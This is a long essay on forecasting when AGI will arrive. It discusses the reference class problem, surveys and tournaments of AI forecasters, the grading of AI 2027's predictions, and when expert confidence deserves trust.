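Philosophers have known this difficulty since at least the nineteenth century as the *reference class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, state it formally. Suppose a case *e* belongs to two classes, *A* and *B*, neither of which contains the other. The problem arises when an outcome *F* is more common in one class than in the other:

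$$e\in A,\quad e\in B,\quad P(F\mid A)\neq P(F\mid B)$$

In one example, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Ten of the attendees were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as an ordinary attendee, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the counts wouldn't settle the matter.

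Using the narrowest class that fits doesn't help, because the class of Canadian Scouts contains only Alfred. Getting enough cases means ignoring some of his features, and the frequencies don't show which ones are safe to ignore. This problem is hard to escape because, as Hájek (2023) explains in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, the right class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear what is relevant without already knowing something about the probabilities.

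Hájek's earlier paper *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) removes part of the puzzle by treating every probability as conditional. On that account, AGI can have one probability given that it is an ambitious research goal and another given that people have prophesied it, without contradiction. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability to use.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about cases where people make many predictions of the same kind. Suppose one hospital model gives each of a thousand patients a 20% chance of returning within twelve weeks, and another gives them 40%. If 390 return, the first model is badly wrong about that group and its designers can correct it. The patients on whom the models disagree become a new reference class for testing the models. A forecast of when AGI will arrive concerns a single event, so it can't be tested this way.

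### Choosing a class more carefully

One remedy is to choose the reference class before seeing what forecast it gives. This would answer much of Yudkowsky's objection in 2005, but it is difficult for AI because most forecasters can guess a class's forecast from its name. They could ask someone who doesn't know the question to gather the cases, or agree on rules for including cases before counting them. Choosing early prevents cherry-picking, but it can't make a class relevant. For example, predictions by people whose names end in N would be useless even if everyone had agreed to use them in advance.

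Forecasters can also use several classes and report the spread, as Davidson did for his first-trial probability. This is more honest than presenting one class as *the* outside view, but the average still depends on how people divide past cases into classes. Suppose three classes give AI a 1%, 10% and 60% chance of arriving by some date. Their average is 24%. If someone splits the 1% class into religious, political and technological prophecies, each still at 1%, the average falls to 15% without any new evidence about AI.

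Comments on *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggest two improvements. One is to test the proposed rules on data and keep those that work, which requires a collection of similar questions whose answers are known. The other is to intersect the classes to get a smaller, more relevant one. For AI, that class might be predicted technologies with a large research field, rapid investment and measurable progress. Each extra condition makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them, until AI is the only one left.

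The most promising approach is to weight each reference class by how similar its causes are to those of AI, and to state the similarity. Reference classes work because things that look alike often share the hidden causes that determine what happens to them. Students, for example, finish work late for much the same reasons every time. Someone who gives little weight to religious prophecies about a new world might explain that the prophets had no working prototype to improve, while AI developers do. Others can dispute that claim more easily than a bare feeling that AI is different.

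An outside view of AI therefore needs some inside view to choose its cases. Causal models need past cases too. Cotra's, for example, relied partly on the record of image recognition. But choosing a reference class can require far fewer causal assumptions than building a full model. Someone who believes that AI progress depends on expensive construction projects can look up how often such projects run late without knowing how much computation AGI requires.

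### Electricity or something else

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposed treating AI like other powerful technologies, including electricity and the internet, and rejected the tendency to treat it as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they wanted to make clear that they opposed the view of AI as an exception. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) contrasted their essay with *AI 2027* and called AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

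A critic in *ai is not normal technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. That inference is weak, whether or not they make it. The change from farming to industry was also very gradual in Hanson's preferred model, so a slow start doesn't show whether AI should be compared to electricity or to industry as a whole.

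*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a post from August 2025, revives Yudkowsky's side of the argument. It claims that the usual base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply when AI can draft an academic paper or start a company in an afternoon. This is a good reason to doubt old figures for how long those tasks take. It is a much weaker reason to discard the record of how long businesses and governments take to change, because a company that can produce a plan in an afternoon may still need years to carry it out.

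Electricity is a useful comparison if AI's effects also have to wait for people to reorganise their work around it. Electrification had to wait for people to wire the factories and decide what to do with the motors. If AI systems can do much of the equivalent work themselves, those delays are a poor guide to how long AI will take. Forecasters can't tell from the history of electricity which of these is true, so they have to look at what AI systems can do and what still holds them back.

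## What past AI forecasts show

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenue and the end of certain jobs, which are easier to check. They have made large mistakes about all of these, but not always in the same direction.

### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had found in the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each date into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if someone named the year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that. He had to judge how to read phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean either a range or a final date.

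Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and the experts' dates looked no different from those of journalists and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala also checked two popular claims about AI forecasters. The claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying turned out to be false. Among the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The claim that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away had more support. Experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

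Armstrong and Sotala weren't surprised that the experts did no better. People get good at judgements they make repeatedly if they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about the arrival of AGI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning a large amount of ordinary work, from "insight". Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will have the insight that solves a famous problem. Someone who uses the growth of computing power to predict when AGI will arrive therefore has to show that AGI requires no new insight, and many of the forecasters didn't.

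These results are a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it. They are weaker evidence that recent forecasts are wrong, because the dates in the other 80 predictions hadn't passed yet. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2026 to 2035, which is when many forecasters expect it now.

It also isn't necessarily a mistake to keep saying "twenty years away" for decades. Suppose someone gives AGI the same chance *p* of arriving in every year. The time until it is 50% likely to have arrived is

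$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When the yearly chance of AGI, *p*, is 3.4%, the median wait is 20 years. If a year passes without AGI, the median wait is still 20 years, so the forecast date moves back by a year. Someone who began making this forecast in 1952 would have seen sixty years without AGI by 2012. If the 3.4% was right, the chance of that was 0.5³, or one in eight, so those sixty years count against the forecaster, though not overwhelmingly. Someone who followed Davidson's method would have lowered the yearly chance as the years passed without AGI.

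### Radiologists, cars and code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. In 2025, radiology employment was growing. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition, but his forecast also depended on how hospitals work, who is liable for a missed tumour and what radiologists do when they aren't reading scans.

Executives at self-driving car companies knew their industry well, but many still promised widespread driverless cars years too early. Cruise, one of the best-known developers, no longer exists. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, so the executives were wrong mainly about how soon and how widely the technology would spread.

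Amodei made a similar mistake in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by between June and September. Anthropic says its own AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the later date. Anthropic is also not a typical employer of programmers.

*2025 in AI predictions* grades several other forecasts whose dates were too early. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The reviewer graded Musk's prediction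 mostly false and the other two false.

People remember bold predictions that failed, so examples like these can't show how often forecasters are too early. Measuring that requires asking a group of people the same questions in advance and scoring all their answers.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* swaps the two totals, but the institute's count of experts by field adds up to 80.

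Participants revised their forecasts over four stages, working in teams that wrote down their main arguments. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for persuasive arguments. Because forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be paid, the institute scored the long-run questions using *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views. Some participants later explained that the two groups had begun exchanging arguments only after months of work, when people were tired, and had done so in written comment threads.

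By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. For AI, it gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians.

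| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they gave each outcome a probability below 50%. Their probabilities were about two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. The four surprises were not independent, because language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading at the same time and for many of the same reasons. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. If all four results came from a single surprise, they favour the experts by between about 2 and 4 to 1.

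Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

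In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The climate questions were about costs and working equipment, so they resemble forecasts of driverless cars more than forecasts of test scores. The climate results suggest that skilled forecasters, too, can be over-optimistic about how quickly people will build and install a new technology.

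Both groups easily outperformed a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

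### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

The comparison used estimates of risk, so it doesn't directly test anyone's AI timeline. It also measured accuracy on only 38 resolved questions across several subjects. So little data could miss a weak link between skill and long-run views, but so far the short-run scores give no good reason to prefer one group's view of 2100.

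The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, while the AI experts' was 2046. The definition included passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Only nine AI experts answered this question, so a few more responses could have changed their median noticeably.

The long-run forecasts also contained some contradictions. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a median of only 3% that this would happen by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them must have given inconsistent answers. They also gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to substitute fully for human labour or transform the economy to a similar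 degree. That is hard to compare with a median of 2060 for a system that can pass some tests, so quoting either figure as *the* superforecasters' timeline is misleading.

### Why test scores surprised people

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) describes a smaller experiment with two of the same benchmarks. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts from the forecasting platform Hypermind of the best scores AI systems would reach each June over the next four years. For June 2022 the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the actual score was 50.3%. Nearly all of the increase came from one system, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%.

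The superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament made their first forecasts at about the time Minerva came out. They gave only a 5% chance that the best score on MATH would exceed 55% in 2024, although the record was already around 50%. Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time to look for new results. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, but the forecasts were still too low.

A year later, forecasters did better. The record on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, while the score on MMLU was somewhat above his median. He ranked the Metaculus community about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He correctly expected larger models to account for most of the progress on MMLU, but forgot that developers would also train them on more data.

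Steinhardt had previously thought, mainly from informal conversations with AI experts, that they underestimated progress more than anyone else. But when experts wrote down probabilities and could win a little money, they were more accurate than the generalist forecasters. Steinhardt attributes this partly to effort and partly to selection, since experts who choose to register a forecast may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

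People can dispute a test score because they disagree about what the test allows. One reader asked why it shouldn't count that GPT-4, when able to run code, had reached 84.3% on MATH soon after the deadline. Someone involved in setting the question replied that its rules excluded calculators, because a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The same forecast could therefore have been about right or much too low, depending on a rule that most readers of the score wouldn't know about.

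### Expert dates that move

Surveys of AI researchers show how opinion has changed, but nobody can yet score their forecasts of AGI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and compared their answers with a similar survey from 2016. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*high-level machine intelligence*), and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply (*full automation of labour*).

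| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet their dates are more than sixty years apart in each survey. The answers also depended on the format of the question. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely, while others gave the probability that it would exist by certain years. In 2023, answers in the first format implied a wait of 17 years, and answers in the second implied 34.

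The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is therefore smaller than the effect of changing the question's format. It still seems to be a real change of opinion, because both surveys used both formats. The later survey included researchers from more conferences and journals, but the researchers from the added venues had views similar to the rest.

It is less clear why they changed their minds. Researchers in both surveys also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, those dates moved only one year earlier between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had dates that had moved later since then. If researchers had reached their AGI dates by adding up the remaining steps, the two kinds of forecast would probably have moved more closely together. ChatGPT came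 out between the surveys, and it may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

Metaculus's AGI forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The median for its more demanding AGI question was 2040 in October 2022, according to Hadshar. It fell to April 2030 by early 2025, then rose to October 2032 by July 2026. The median for the easier question was 2028 in both 2022 and July 2026.

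The median forecast for AGI can move later simply because time has passed without AGI, even if forecasters haven't changed their minds. If they had kept giving AGI the same chance of arriving each year, the median would have moved back by a year and a half in the year and a half after early 2025. It moved back by about two and a half years, so the forecasters had probably also become slightly more cautious about how soon AGI would arrive.

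### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews their answers. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they weren't the kind of sceptics who might have underestimated progress on benchmarks in the past.

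| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after a new OpenAI model | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% after the same model | 88% | 80.9% |
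| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were quite good, and the one with the largest error was too pessimistic. The revenue forecast was much worse. Its starting figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, faster than enthusiasts expected, which counts against the view that AI deployment always disappoints.

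The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may have come more from flaws in the test than from misjudging AI progress. Epoch AI thought that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's questions were faulty. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 later found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed. That is about 82 of all 500 problems, or 16%. A model that could solve every fair problem might still have scored below the predicted 88%.

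Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This is understandable, because people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, who argues for timelines of several decades, as an example. RE-Bench tasks, like those behind METR's time horizons, are tidier than real research, so Erdil could expect the same benchmark scores as Lifland and still think AGI is decades away. A correct benchmark forecast therefore supports a date for AGI only to the extent that the benchmark measures progress on the remaining obstacles to AGI.

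### *AI 2027* against the real 2025

*AI 2027* also made detailed predictions for 2025, which the AI Futures Project later checked in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each of 15 numerical predictions, the project estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 meant that progress was on schedule, and 0.5 meant that it was half as fast. The project concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

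That figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Counting each of the 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly grown about as predicted. The authors preferred to average by category because they were more interested in what AI could do, and this gave a lower figure.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only from 72% to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. At the end of 2025, the authors thought AI was speeding up AI companies' software research about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. They had since lowered their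 estimate for early 2025. In a randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025, METR found that programmers took longer when they were allowed to use the tools.

The prediction about METR's time horizon was the hardest to grade. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A reader could fairly call the forecast a success or a failure, depending on which curve they treat as the prediction.

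The written parts of the scenario did better. AI agents that could book trips and write code arrived as predicted, and the personal assistants struggled to find users. The forecasters had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but they later estimated the real lead at zero to two months. One reader objected that they hadn't named the leading company, and thought phrases like "frequently updated" were too vague to grade. Such vagueness is a problem when people grade their own forecasts, even if they try to be fair, because they know what they meant to say.

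If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With computing power and staff also expected to grow more slowly than before, the step would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation extends one year's average over several more years, and some of the measures behind that average are moving at very different speeds.

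Some of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts erred in the other direction. In 2021 he described what he thought AI would be like each year until 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions it lists, he expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. The writer co-authored *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly review, but it shows that someone with short timelines can also expect particular events too late.

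### What hasn't been settled

In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. As in 2025, revenue seems ahead of the scenario, while OpenAI's valuation is well behind it.

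The time-horizon forecast will be harder to meet. The same typical run of the model put the 80% horizon at about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The best figure in May was about three hours, so reaching 120 would take more than five doublings. At four months each, those would take until early 2028. Even if a newer system had such a long horizon, METR's current tasks couldn't measure it reliably.

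*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, because open-source models had kept up better than the essay predicted. The other four were still open or too early to grade. The intermediate predictions that are on track slightly support the essay's timeline, but people who expected AGI much later could have made some of them too.

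When these dates pass, the result may be less informative than people expect. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance. Suppose someone else gives it 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the result favours the 6% forecast by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1, whereas its arrival would favour the 50% forecast by about 8 to 1.

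The tournament's question for 2030 is even more lopsided. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have been only slightly more accurate, with 99% on the correct outcome against the experts' 91%.

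## When confidence is evidence of understanding

Nobody can check an AGI date in advance, so listeners often go by how sure the forecaster sounds. Sometimes that is sensible. For example, it's wise to leave a building when an experienced firefighter orders everyone out, even if the firefighter can't say why. Someone who feels equally sure that AGI will arrive in 2029 may have much less basis for that confidence.

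Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to work out when expert intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt he could tell how each would perform in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in them.

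### Regular signs and the chance to learn them

The two psychologists agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable signs of what will happen, and enough practice to learn them. Nurses caring for newborns, for example, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs, including some that weren't yet in the medical literature. A share trader may have just as much experience but lacks reliable public signs to learn from, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

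People can learn from imperfect signs. A good poker player, for example, loses many hands but still gets better at recognising favourable bets. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Forecasts of next year's AI test scores partly meet these conditions. The scores come out regularly, and forecasters who had badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in 2022 did much better in 2023. But a few rounds of forecasting give far less practice than a nurse gets, and a new kind of AI system can make the old signs useless.

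Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't meet the conditions, because nobody has seen AGI arrive. Forecasters get plenty of feedback, but much of it is misleading. Someone who expects AGI soon keeps hearing about new benchmark records, while someone who expects it to take decades keeps hearing about disappointing products. Both can become more confident every year without getting better at predicting the date. Kahneman and Klein give an extreme example of misleading feedback, a doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and confirmed his hunches.

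People can also be expert in only part of their job. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Likewise, an AI researcher may have excellent intuitions about which experiment will work but poor ones about when companies will replace their staff. Hinton's forecast about radiologists seems to have been a mistake of this kind.

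In research published in 2005, Tetlock found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, since history can depend on accidents such as whether the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male. Tetlock's finding doesn't establish this, because the experts may have done badly because they rarely got useful feedback, even if reliable signs existed. AI progress also depends partly on computing power, which has grown more steadily than most things in politics. This is a reason to take calculations based on computing power seriously, but it doesn't make anyone's intuition about the date more reliable. If long-term forecasting is impossible, people who are sure that AGI is a century away are just as overconfident as people who are sure it will arrive in 2029.

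The two conditions apply to intuitions rather than written models, which other people can check line by line. But a model's author still has to choose the curve and the settings, often by feel. Yudkowsky avoids naming years at all, partly because he fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. A nurse might reasonably say the same about a sick baby, but nobody has had the practice with AGI that would make their intuitions better than stated probabilities.

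### Why a consistent story feels certain

People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore make someone very sure.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2032, or odds of 1 to 4. They then see five benchmark records, each twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't. If the records are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. The new odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if all five records come from the same improvement in one model, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, though they may feel just as convincing. The odds then only double, to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

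Relying on one big theory carries the same danger. Someone who thinks computing power explains everything can fit almost any news about AI into that theory, and someone who thinks all new technologies spread slowly can fit the same news into theirs. Each new example makes the theory seem better supported, even when a rival theory would have predicted it too.

A forecaster's confidence deserves some weight if they have had regular feedback on similar questions, which is more likely for next year's AI test scores than for AGI. Kahneman and Klein say only that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is "not consistently high".

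### What a record can show

A record of past forecasts is better evidence than a confident tone, and even a fairly short one can reveal severe overconfidence. Suppose someone gives ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer, but only 60% do. On ten independent questions, they have about a 5% chance of getting nine or more right, while a well-calibrated person has a 74% chance. However, questions about AI are rarely independent, so ten of them may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

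One spectacular success is much less informative. Suppose a breakthrough happens in 5% of years, and 1,000 forecasters predict each year whether there will be one. None has any insight, but 100 are bold and 900 are cautious.

| | 100 bold forecasters | 900 cautious forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| How often each predicts a breakthrough | 30% of years | 2% of years |
| Number who predict a given breakthrough, on average | 30 | 18 |
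| Share of all years predicted correctly | 68% | 93% |

When a breakthrough comes, 30 of the 48 people who predicted it are bold forecasters, who are wrong far more often overall. Someone who listens only to people who predicted the last breakthrough will therefore hear mostly from the less accurate group. But counting correct years overrates cautious forecasters, since a person who never predicts a breakthrough would be right 95% of the time and miss every breakthrough. A fair assessment needs the probabilities people gave, including for events that didn't happen.

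Yudkowsky's record shows how hard it is in practice to tell whether confidence reflects understanding. By 2022 he was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that this estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time thinking about AI risk. He worried that newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky because of Yudkowsky's large role in starting the field.

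Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, and admitted that he had cherry-picked them. Two are forecasts by Yudkowsky that were clearly wrong. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small institute to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

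A third example comes from the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that would need little computing power and would soon start rewriting its own code. Garfinkel thinks AI's later dependence on huge amounts of computing power and data fits Hanson's side better, though he notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end. One defender of Yudkowsky argued that the evidence favors him instead, because a few simple programs can now learn to solve many kinds of problem, as Yudkowsky had expected. Both have a point, but Yudkowsky's prediction about computing power looks wrong so far.

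In two more examples, Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky treated arguments about AI risk as stronger than they were. In the final example, he complains that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken his own mixed record into account.

Critics objected most to the use of such old views. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and one critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age start an organisation and spend years working on the basis of such a belief. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the new one, since Yudkowsky predicted both times that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

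A forecaster's past mistakes can become less relevant if the forecaster learned from them, but disowning them isn't enough. Garfinkel couldn't find anything in which Yudkowsky explained what his early mistakes had taught him about forecasting. Garfinkel did point to a later satirical dialogue, where Yudkowsky mocks his teenage self and says that almost nobody around him in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts. Yudkowsky admits the mistake there, but the dialogue is weaker evidence that he now guards against overconfidence.

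The 2001 prediction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky called it "only a guess". Suppose he gave a 70% chance to AI arriving between 2005 and 2020, and a sceptic gave it 5%. AI didn't arrive in that period, an outcome to which the sceptic had given 95% and Yudkowsky 30%, so the result favours the sceptic by about 3 to 1. That counts against Yudkowsky, but it's hardly enough to dismiss everything he has said since.

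Cherry-picking is a bigger problem. Someone who makes fifty predictions and is rightly 90% sure of each should get about five wrong. A critic could publish only those five and make a calibrated person look reckless. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he found his examples, and that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about deference. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The examples show that Yudkowsky has been very wrong while sounding sure, but they can't show how often this happens.

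The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who produce important new ideas will always have some bad misses. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but would correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's general view a lot of weight. Ngo added that some people publish their independent impressions while others publish all-things-considered views, so the first group will sound more confident even if their final judgements are equally cautious. Garfinkel answered that being unusually innovative doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. Ngo's advice is better for deciding which arguments to read, but Garfinkel's distinction matters more to someone who needs a probability to plan a career.

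### Questions to ask a forecaster

In a LessWrong argument about short timelines, one commenter claimed that many people had merely picked up their dates from others. He thought you could tell because they couldn't discuss examples in depth or name open questions. Someone else replied that it's normal to learn arguments from other people, and that most people check whether the arguments seem true. A listener can test whether someone understands the arguments by asking a few questions, though people can give good answers without understanding much.

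It helps to ask a confident forecaster for a near-term prediction that other forecasters would reject, because a prediction everyone shares can't show whose AGI date is better. For example, Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts differ by about three years on when the 80% time horizon will reach eight hours, so we should soon see which is closer, if METR can measure horizons that long. But a bold guess can come true by luck, and someone can extend a trend correctly for years without knowing what drives it or when it will stop.

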